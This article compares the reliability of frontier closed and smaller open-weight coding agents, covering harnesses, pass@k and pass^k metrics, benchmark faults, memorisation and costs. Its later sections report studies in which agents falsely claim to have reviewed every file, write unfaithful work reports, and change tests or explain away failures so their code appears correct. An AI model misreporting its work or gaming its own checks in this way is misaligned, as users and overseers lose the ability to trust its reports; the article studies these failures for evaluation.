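# Measuring the reliability gap between frontier and smaller open-weight coding agents

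## What a coding agent is and which models are being compared

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself. It reads the files, changes them, runs the program and stops when the job appears to be done. Some agents run on closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service, and others run on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Agents on the best closed models generally fail less often, but it is hard to say how much less, because two models can have similar scores on one test and very different scores on another.

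Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solves 74.2% of DeepSWE, a public set of software engineering tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, solves 71.3%. On AI SWE, a set of tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, Ergo solves 65.4% and Opus 5.5 solves 85.3%, which means Ergo fails 2.4 times as often. Amazon ran both models on both tests, so a difference between two laboratories' methods can't explain why Ergo leads on one and trails on the other.

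Whether a model's weights are public can't fully explain why open-weight models do worse on the private benchmark than on the public one, because two older closed models drop as well. GPT-5.5 goes from 69.2% on DeepSWE to 55.3% on AI SWE, and Opus 4.8 goes from 60.1% to 40.8%. The current closed models in Amazon's comparison are the only ones that score higher on AI SWE.

Comparisons involving much smaller models are similarly unclear. In the model card for Qwen3.8-27B, Alibaba's Qwen team reports that the model scored eight points higher than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, but five points lower on another, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The first result is weaker evidence because, according to a footnote, Qwen corrected faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and tested the other models on the corrected version, but took the Opus 4.6 score from the official report.

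### One trial, from bug report to hidden tests

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, so it can't open a file. The software that connects it to a project is called a harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes the harness as the system prompt, the tools and the context management around the model. Developers use harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode every day, while mini-SWE-agent is a deliberately minimal harness that gives the model one tool, a command line.

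Suppose a user of a calendar library reports that adding one year to 29 February 2024 crashes the program, and asks for it to return 28 February 2025 instead. To test an agent on this report, an evaluator starts a container, an isolated copy of the project with everything it needs to run. The harness then sends the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the available tools, and the report.

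The model replies with a tool call, which is a few lines in a fixed format that name a tool and what to do with it, such as searching the project for the function that adds years. The harness carries out the search, appends the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which completes one step. In later steps the model might open the file, write a short script that reproduces the crash, edit the function, and run the script again. Hard tasks take many steps. In Liu and Han's study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps under Claude Code and 141 under mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

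The trial ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or text. The evaluator then runs tests that the agent never saw. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real reports from open-source projects, these include tests from the developers' own repair, along with older tests that the agent's repair must not break. The trial passes only if every test passes, so an agent gets no partial credit for finding the right function.

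A trial can go wrong at any point along this path. The model might misread the request and replace the crash with an error message when the user wanted a date. The trial will then fail even if the model does everything afterwards competently.

Edits can also fail to apply. Many editing tools require the model to reproduce exactly the lines it wants to replace, so a single wrong indent can make the harness reject the edit. The harness then returns an error and the model can try again, so one malformed edit usually uses up only one step. A model that keeps producing them may run out of steps.

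Long trials can also fill a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, because each step resends the history so far. Qwen3.8-27B has a window of 262,144 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Claude Code and OpenCode compact the history to make room, which can drop a detail such as which date the user asked for. mini-SWE-agent doesn't compact the history, so it stops when the window overflows. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent on 45 hard tasks, overflow ended 11 of the trials. Some of those 11 would probably have failed anyway, because the model also failed most of the same tasks in the other two harnesses, where overflow was rare.

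Some trials stop too early because providers and harnesses cap the length of a single reply, and a model that reasons at length can hit the cap before it makes a tool call. Claude Code prompts the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't, and on a larger set of easier tasks Liu and Han counted 34 trials of Qwen3.8-27B that ended this way, 33 of which failed. Other trials run too long. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, describes agents that got stuck in a loop and produced repetitive gibberish until the orchestrating software stopped them after four hours.

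The last kind of failure is the hardest to notice. The model repairs the function for adding a year but overlooks the one for subtracting a year. It then runs its own script without a crash and reports that the bug is fixed. Nothing in the final message would alert the user to the mistake. A benchmark's hidden tests detect it, but a programmer with a new bug usually doesn't have such tests.

### Configurations, runs and rates

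The outcome depends on the harness as well as the model, so each test evaluates a configuration, which is a particular model in a particular harness with the settings held fixed. A trial is one attempt by a configuration at a task. A run is one pass through the whole task set, with one trial per task, and a rerun repeats it with nothing changed. The pass rate is the share of trials that succeed, and the error rate is the share that fail.

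Liu and Han exclude trials that ended because a server went down, so one of their runs of Qwen3.8-27B in Claude Code on the 45 hard tasks has a result of 19 out of 43. The rerun gave 20 out of 45. Opus 5.5, in the same harness on the same tasks, passed 36, 37 and 36 in three runs.

The table compares one run of each model on the hard tasks with one run on the easier ones, using the pass rates Liu and Han report for Claude Code. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

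| Task set | Qwen3.8-27B passes | Opus 5.5 passes | Gap in pass rate | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 hard tasks | 44% | 80% | 36 points | 2.8 |
| About 447 easier tasks | 78% | 94% | 16 points | 3.9 |

The gap is less than half as large in percentage points on easier tasks as on hard ones, but it is larger as a ratio. Both descriptions are correct, so someone could choose whichever supports their view.

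### Two very different kinds of open-weight model

A frontier model here means one of the most capable models publicly available at a given date. All current frontier models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 was the leader on December 3, 2026. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are also frontier models. The date matters because Amazon already lists GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as the previous generation.

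"Open-weight" covers a much wider range, which is easiest to see by comparing what each model needs to run. A model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, normally all have to be in fast memory while it runs. At 16 bits each, a billion parameters take up two gigabytes. Operators often round them to 8 or 4 bits to save space, though this can reduce quality. Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which saves computation by using only a fraction of the parameters for each token, but the full set still has to be in memory.

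The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill ten of NVIDIA's H200s, a common data-centre accelerator with 141 gigabytes of memory. The hardware listed on the card is a Dell server with NVIDIA's newer B300 chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model with additional training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Ergo is smaller, with 1.1 trillion parameters and 55 billion active, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026). Its weights still take up roughly 550 gigabytes at 4 bits. Anyone may download these models, but running them takes a data centre, or at least a very expensive server.

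Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. imec ran it at 8 bits on a single H200, which rents for $4.54 an hour. At 4 bits it needs 17 to 19 gigabytes of memory in total, according to *Qwen3.8-27B*, a page from Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally. A good gaming card has that much. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so it needs somewhat more memory than Qwen3.8-27B and much less computation. GLM-5.3-Flash, the light version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, is at the larger end of this group, and imec ran it on four H200s. DeepSeek's Flash models also belong in this group because they are their developer's light versions.

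Debates about open-weight models often confuse these two groups. One person quotes a three-month lag behind the frontier, and another takes it to describe a model they could run on their own workstation. Raschka's lag figures for December, about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and six for Ergo, are for models with a trillion parameters or more. They don't cover Qwen3.8-27B, which could be much further behind, or further behind only on some kinds of work.

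Some evidence suggests that the gap between the two groups is large. On version 1.1 of DeepSWE, Moonshot AI reports 67.5% for Kimi K3, and Qwen reports 42.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. The developers used different harnesses, so the 25-point difference is only approximate. However, Kimi K3 scores 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent, so at least its result doesn't seem to depend on Moonshot's own harness.

The smaller models also perform differently from one another. On the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed 11 and then 10, about half as many as Qwen3.8-27B or GLM-5.3-Flash. The gap between frontier and small open models therefore depends on which small model is compared, even on one task set in one harness.

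### Who needs the number

People most often ask about the reliability gap because they have to choose a model. imec's article starts from its clients' questions about whether to stay with the frontier companies, when to invest in their own hardware, and whether to switch to the newest open-weight release. Running 64 coding tasks through Qwen3.8-27B in Claude Code cost imec $10.26 in rented hardware, compared with about $98 for the same workload at Anthropic's prices. The small model solved 33 of the 64. The choice depends almost entirely on how many more a frontier model would have solved. If it would have solved ten more, the firm that picks the small model saves about $88 but gets ten extra failures. That is about $9 saved per extra failure, and very few developers can find and repair a bad fix for $9. If the difference were only one task, the small model would look like a bargain.

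An agent's error rate also determines how much checking its work needs. If a company's own work resembled the easier tasks in the table, which is a generous assumption, Qwen3.8-27B would get about 22 of 100 fixes wrong and Opus 5.5 about 6. A reviewer who examined one fix in ten and caught every fault in that sample would still miss about 20 bad fixes from Qwen3.8-27B and about 5 from Opus 5.5. A team that is comfortable spot-checking Opus 5.5 may have to read every fix from Qwen3.8-27B, and that reading could easily cost more than the model.

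A third group, people who worry about misuse, cares about how fast capability spreads. The maker of a closed model can watch how customers use it, refuse some requests and cut off accounts, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. For this group, the gap is a rough measure of how long society has after an ability first appears before its inventor loses control of it. That time depends on who wants to use the ability, because a government or a well-funded company can run the largest open-weight models without permission, while almost anybody can run the smaller ones.

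## Deciding which failures to count

People use "error rate" for at least four quantities: the share of trials that fail, the share of tasks that an agent fails at least once, the share of work that an agent wrongly reports as done, and the share of requests to a model's provider that fail. A smaller open-weight model can do much worse than a frontier model on one of these and just as well on another.

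Failed requests are the easiest failures to count, because any company that passes requests from harnesses to model providers can log them. Requesty, one such company, published a table in April 2026 in which 2.5% of requests from the coding agent Roo Code failed, compared with 7.0% from Claude Code. These rates are useful to whoever keeps the service running, but they don't measure how many tasks each agent solves. A request can fail because a server is overloaded or a customer has hit a usage limit, and the harness can send it again. If one failed request ruined a trial, an agent with a 7% failure rate would finish a task of 100 requests less than once in a thousand attempts. An agent can also submit a wrong repair every time even if all its requests succeed.

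### Solving a task once or every time

Evaluators call the ordinary pass rate pass@1 because it allows one attempt per task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which matters more to someone who can try several times and keep one that works. Someone who needs the job to work every time cares about pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

An evaluator usually has more than k trials of each task and can use all of them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Their estimators consider every group of k trials that one could pick from the ten. If an agent succeeds in c of its m trials on a task, then for that task:

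pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures in the formula for pass@k, and only successes in the formula for pass^k. The evaluator then averages each result over all tasks.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, give the example of an agent that solves a task in three trials out of five. Its pass@1 is 60%. The five trials can form ten different groups of three. Every group contains at least one success, because only two trials failed, so pass@3 is 100%. Only one group consists entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 10%. The same five trials could therefore support a claim that the agent always solves the task or that it hardly ever does so reliably.

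The attempts in these formulas have to be whole trials. In an example from *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), two agents each make one submission. The first passes four of ten unit tests, and the second passes two of five. Both submissions are wrong, and both pass 40% of their tests. But if the evaluator counts each test as an attempt, pass@5 is 97.6% for the first agent and 100% for the second.

### Why an agent keeps failing the same tasks

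Bjarnason and colleagues' results show that calculating pass^5 by raising pass@1 to the fifth power, instead of running repeated trials, can give a badly wrong answer. The table covers two open-weight models in different harnesses: DeepSWE-preview (32 billion parameters, not to be confused with the DeepSWE benchmark) and Mistral's Devstral-2 (123 billion). The rows that assume equally hard tasks are calculated from pass@1.

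| | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral-2 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass@5, measured | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass@5 if all tasks were equally hard | 87.9% | 99.4% |
| pass^5, measured | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| pass^5 if all tasks were equally hard | 0.5% | 10.3% |

DeepSWE-preview solves a task on five straight attempts about 30 times as often as the shortcut predicts, and extra attempts help it much less than predicted.

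Both errors arise because failures concentrate on particular tasks. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and an agent always solves one and never solves the other. Its pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 are all 50%, because repetition changes nothing. If it instead had an even chance of solving each task on every attempt, pass@1 would still be 50%, but pass@5 would be 97% and pass^5 would be 3%. Real agents are somewhere in between. Devstral-2 is closer to the first case, solving about half of the tasks in all five attempts and about a quarter in none.

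*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) found the same pattern by running four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent. For almost every task, a model's five trials either all passed or all failed. One reason is that a model tends to misread a bug report the same way each time. The correct fix for one bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, was to remove an automatic data conversion. Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead added a warning about the conversion, and all five of its trials failed. GPT-5 misread the report in the same way and also failed all five. Mehta adds that a model's wrong patches for one task resemble each other much more than they resemble its patches for other tasks, although some similarity is inevitable because they edit the same code.

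The fifth power of pass@1 gives the chance that an agent completes five different tasks picked at random from the benchmark, which is about 10% for Devstral-2. Its pass^5 of 49% is the chance that it completes a single task on all five attempts. Quoting pass^5 as the chance of getting through a day's work without a mistake makes the agent sound much more reliable than it is.

### How the measure changes the gap

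Hamdi and colleagues tested closed and open-weight models on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method for simulating how structures bend and move. Each model attempted each task five times. The table compares Claude Opus 5 with DeepSeek V4 Flash in SimpleAgent, a minimal harness that lets a model run code and revise it before submitting. The ratios are calculated from the published rates.

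| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gap | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 85.9% | 65.9% | 20.0 points | 2.4 |
| pass@3 | 96.5% | 80.0% | 16.5 points | 5.7 |
| pass^3 | 77.1% | 53.5% | 23.6 points | 2.0 |

The small model's failure rate is two to nearly six times as high as Opus 5's on the same tasks and trials. The largest ratio is the least trustworthy because Opus 5's 3.5% failure rate on pass@3 comes from just three of the 17 tasks, so one more or one fewer difficult task could change the ratio a lot.

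DeepSeek V4 Flash is also more consistent than one might expect of a small open-weight model. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, has almost the same pass@3 in SimpleAgent (80.6%), but its pass^3 is only 38.2%.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that gave models three attempts at each of 284 tasks. The tasks involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. In mini-SWE-agent, Opus 4.7 scored 38.9% on pass@1 and 27.1% on pass^3, while GLM 5, the best open-weight model tested, scored 24.0% and 11.6%. Opus 4.7 succeeded 1.6 times as often as GLM 5 on single attempts, and 2.3 times as often when all three attempts had to pass.

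GLM 5's inconsistency seems to come with its lower pass rate rather than with its open weights, since the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same results, with 23.7% and 11.3%. But pass rate doesn't completely determine consistency. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent both passed about 32% of single attempts, but Sonnet 4.6 passed all three attempts on 14.4% of tasks and Opus 4.6 on 21.1%.

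Evaluators also have to decide how good a solution must be to count as a success. On SWE Atlas's refactoring tasks, every model kept the software working in 60% to 80% of attempts. Raghavendra and colleagues also required the agent to remove code that the change had made redundant and to leave the project easy to maintain, and used a language model to judge both. With these requirements, success rates were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Running only the tests misses these failures, though the next person to edit the code will probably notice them.

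*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) awards partial credit instead. The benchmark consists of 100 changes to large software projects. Experienced engineers wrote the changes, and the team selected them because they were difficult for current models. A grader checks a list of weighted requirements. Missing an essential requirement caps the score, and breaking certain rules, such as the rule against editing the project's own tests, reduces it to zero. Each model made five attempts per task.

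Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on partial credit, about twice DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 32.5%. It earned full credit in 26.6% of runs, about nine times DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 3.0%. If every run without full credit counts as a failure, Opus 5.5 failed 73.4% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 97.0%, only about 1.3 times as many. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max had a slightly higher partial-credit score than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 33.5%, but earned full credit in just five of 500 runs (1.0%), each on a different task.

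Full credit is closer to what most users want, since a team can't release half a change. But it is a poor way to compare weak models on hard tasks, because nearly all their runs fail and a few lucky successes determine their ranking. Partial credit separates them better, but a score of 33% doesn't mean an agent saves a third of the work, because finishing someone else's half-built change can take longer than starting again.

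### Wrong work that looks finished

A trial that stops with an error wastes time, but at least the user knows it failed. A wrong patch that looks finished is worse, but an ordinary pass rate counts the two equally.

The difference between submitting a patch and passing the tests was large in Mehta's experiment. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every trial but passed the tests in only 44%. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from 2025, submitted in 99% and passed in 18%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet submitted in 97% and passed in 65%. Gemini 3.1 Pro would rank last of these agents by submission rate, at 70%, but it passed in 50% of trials, more than GPT-5.

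Mehta calls a task a "silent semantic failure" when a model submits a patch on all five attempts and every patch is wrong. This happened on 33 of the 50 tasks for Llama 4 Maverick, 19 for GPT-5, 7 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Checking whether repeated attempts agree won't reliably expose these failures, because the model keeps making the same mistake. Asking the model to explain the bug before editing made no meaningful difference to pass rates, which rose from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5 and fell from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude.

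Mehta also gave the agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, but all four models edited it in 60% to 90% of trials. Only GPT-5 often left it unchanged, in 40% of its trials. Most coding benchmarks can't detect this failure because every task in them needs a change.

Those models are fairly old, but Hamdi and colleagues' results allow a similar count for newer ones. Each model made 170 attempts across two harnesses. Some failures were visible because the agent reached its text or time limit or never submitted anything. In the rest, the agent submitted wrong code. Subtracting the visible failures from all failures gives the number of wrong submissions, shown below.

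| Model | Failed trials out of 170 | Wrong code submitted | No submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73 | 68 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 63 | 37 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 76 | 59 | 17 |

Kimi K3 fails 2.5 times as often as Opus 5, but it submits wrong code only 1.9 times as often. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash have similar total numbers of failures, but almost all of Luna's are failures a user could miss.

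Hamdi and colleagues examined why the tests that agents ran before submitting hadn't caught their errors. In 73% of the 249 wrong submissions from all six models they ran in both harnesses, the agent had tested too narrow a range of cases. In 28.5%, the tests and the code shared a mistake, such as a quantity the agent had misunderstood in both. In 12%, a test disagreed with the code and the agent changed the test or explained the result away. These problems affected Opus 5 as well as the open-weight models, so an agent's report that its own tests all passed is weak evidence that its code is correct.

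### Reports of work that never happened

An agent can also misreport what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking agents to review collections of files and describe what their review had covered. Each collection, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, fit in the model's context window.

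The researchers then searched the record of each run for lines of text that appeared in only one file. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one such line from it. This standard is generous because an agent could meet it without reading most of the file. A language model compared the final report with the list of unopened files and classified the report as admitting that files were left unopened, omitting this, or falsely claiming a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading in either of the last two cases.

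Across 12 models, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading. The table shows selected models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Misleading report | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 40 | 75% |
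| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 56 | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 40 | 21 | 39 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open-weight) | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | 33 | 10 | 57 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 43 | 10 | 47 | 82% |

The large gap in solving tasks mostly disappears here. Qwen3.8-27B opened every file slightly more often than Opus 5 and gave fewer misleading reports than GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3-Flash was about as honest as Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 misled the user least often of any model in the study, but still did so in more than a third of its runs.

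The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the closed models ran in their own companies' harnesses while all the open-weight models ran in Claude Code. There were only five review tasks, and the researchers refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the tasks may be especially likely to expose failures in Claude models. Reviewing files also differs from repairing a bug, where hidden tests can at least check the result. Still, the table gives little reason to assume that a model which solves more tasks will describe its work more honestly.

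The researchers planted defects in the files and found that the false claims mattered in practice. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but their users knew to look further.

False reports are common in everyday use too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. An agent can fix a bug correctly and still describe a test it never ran, so this figure isn't the share of tasks that failed. In a separate set of cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more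 messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. These averages exclude the time the user spent reading and thinking, and the cases that nobody noticed.

### Which measure suits which user

Pass@1 is the right metric for a developer who makes one attempt at each task and reads every fix before accepting it. Each failure requires roughly one review and one repair, so the developer's extra work depends on the average number of failures.

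Pass@k suits a team that can check results independently, for example with tests its own programmers wrote. Without such a check, the team has no good way to choose between several patches. Extra attempts can help a lot when the team can identify the correct one. In Mehta's experiment, taking the best of three attempts raised GPT-5 from 44% to 58% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 65% to 74%.

Pass^k is more useful to someone who runs the same job repeatedly, such as a company that offers customers an automatic upgrade and needs it to work for each of them. The choice between pass@k and pass^k can change which frontier model ranks higher. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra earned it in all five runs on 15 tasks and Opus 5.5 on only 9. Vrdoljak and colleagues recommend Opus 5.5 to users who can verify several attempts, and Astra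 to users who need a single attempt to be right. The second recommendation is questionable, because a single run of Opus 5.5 was slightly more likely to earn full credit (26.6% against Astra's 23.4%). Astra's consistency helps mainly when users already know which tasks it can do.

Someone who accepts an agent's work without reading it should count wrong submissions per 100 tasks, and treat it as much less serious when the agent reports that it couldn't do a task. By that count, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been a safer choice than Claude 4.5 Sonnet in Mehta's experiment, even though it solved fewer tasks, because it submitted about 20 wrong patches per 100 trials, compared with about 32 for Claude.

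## Choosing tasks that can show a difference

The choice of tasks can change the gap even more than the choice of measure. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, 7 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a gap of 34 points. In each PortBench task, the agent gets a working command-line tool and must reproduce it in another programming language.

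CAISI used the same harness for both benchmarks and committed to its benchmark list in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. DeepSeek's technical report used benchmarks DeepSeek selected, and V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on those.

The table adds results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another large open-weight model.

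| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 75% | 42% |

Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, placed its coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, 19 on PortBench, and 15 (44% to 59%) on the public DeepSWE leaderboard, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. Z.ai's claim looks too generous on all three tests, but how much too generous depends on the test.

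### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A task that both models always solve, or that neither ever solves, can't separate them. CAISI combines its benchmarks with a formula that shows how quickly the gap shrinks towards these extremes. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Under this formula, a fixed advantage in ability multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by the same factor on every task. In the table, the stronger model's odds are always four times the weaker model's.

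| Tasks | Weaker model passes | Stronger model passes | Gap | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 points | 3.9 |
| Medium | 33% | 67% | 33 points | 2.0 |
| Very hard | 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 points | 1.03 |

The models differ in ability by the same amount in every row, but someone who saw only the pass rates in the first or last row might think the models were nearly the same.

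Many public benchmarks are now in the first row. On SvelteBench, which tests code for a web framework, 39 models share a perfect score, including GPT-6 Astra and the much lighter DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Making a test harder can reveal a larger gap, as it did with Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out from a command line. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on version 2.1 and GPT-6 Astra 89.9%, while on version 4 Kimi K3 scored 21.5% and Astra 57.9%. One of the newer tasks is to rewrite part of a library for analysing networks so that it runs at least 5,000 times as fast.

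That 36-point gap may already be out of date. In October, Moonshot AI reported 65.7% on the same test for its further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot and Cognition may have used different settings, but an improvement that large suggests that part of the gap came from how Kimi K3 was trained, not from a limit on what an open-weight model can do.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

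OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

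The most common fault was tests that required one particular implementation. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so an agent that fixes the bug but names its function something else fails. Other tests checked behavior that the task description didn't mention. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but the developers' original change fixed three, and the tests cover all of them.

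About 82 of the benchmark's tasks (16%) are faulty. If neither GPT-5.5 nor DeepSeek V4 Pro could pass any of them, only about 3 of GPT-5.5's 19 failures per 100 tasks would be on sound tasks, compared with about 10 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 26. DeepSeek V4 Pro would then fail sound tasks more than three times as often as GPT-5.5, compared with 1.4 times as often in the published scores. This correction is rough because models do pass some of the faulty tasks. Opus 4.8 couldn't have reached 87% otherwise. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives a lower estimate, with errors in 5% to 10% of tasks, but also calls the benchmark flawed.

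Models can pass a faulty task by remembering the answer. The bug reports and their fixes have been public for years, and developers train models on the projects they come from. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, and each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the report for some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code that fixed a bug in Astropy, apparently the same bug that Claude 4.5 Sonnet misread all five times in Mehta's experiment. Training a model on the right material therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it reliably.

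OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. That benchmark is also public, and Qwen's corrections to it suggest that it has faulty tasks too.

### Why the gap was so much larger on PortBench

The most obvious explanation is memorisation, which may have inflated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the public test but not on PortBench, which no developer could have trained on. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, dropped by 32 points between the two tests, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so if memorisation is responsible, it isn't limited to open-weight models. It could still narrow the gap on public tests, since remembering a fix helps most when a model couldn't have worked it out.

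New tasks of the same kind as SWE-bench's offer a better check. SWE-rebench collects recent repairs from GitHub. According to AI-Radar, Opus 4.6 solved about 52% of 48 tasks from January 2026, and the three best open-weight models solved 40% to 44%. This gap of 8 to 12 points is larger than the 5 points between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified but smaller than the 16 on PortBench. It is weak evidence that memorisation hides part of the gap, because SWE-rebench tested different open-weight models and 48 tasks is a very small sample.

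Difficulty could explain more of why the gap is larger on PortBench. On the sound tasks in SWE-bench Verified, by the rough correction above, GPT-5.5's odds of success are about four times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The same advantage on PortBench, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, would give GPT-5.5 a score of about 76%. It scored 78%. The close match is partly luck, because GPT-5.5 has so few failures left after the correction that a handful more would change the fourfold estimate a lot. Still, a single difference in ability could produce both the small gap on SWE-bench Verified and the large one on PortBench.

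It can't explain the results for Opus 4.8, which beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench. GPT-5.5 seems unusually good at translating programs, which is a narrower skill than repairing bugs. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.8 by 13.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 17 on PortBench, so much of the jump from 7 to 34 points in its gap to GPT-5.5 comes from choosing GPT-5.5 as the frontier model.

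PortBench is also scored differently. CAISI gives each port credit for the share of hidden tests it passes, so DeepSeek V4 Pro could have scored 44% without finishing any of the tools. Partial credit can't have caused the low score, because requiring every test to pass would only lower it further. But partial credit does mean that a 34-point gap on PortBench isn't 34 extra failures per 100 tasks, and the actual number can't be worked out from these scores.

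### Code that a maintainer would merge

A project's maintainers may reject code that passes every test. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether maintainers would accept an agent's change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

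The developers divided their requirements into blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and less serious ones, such as style. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other change passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the requirements it meets.

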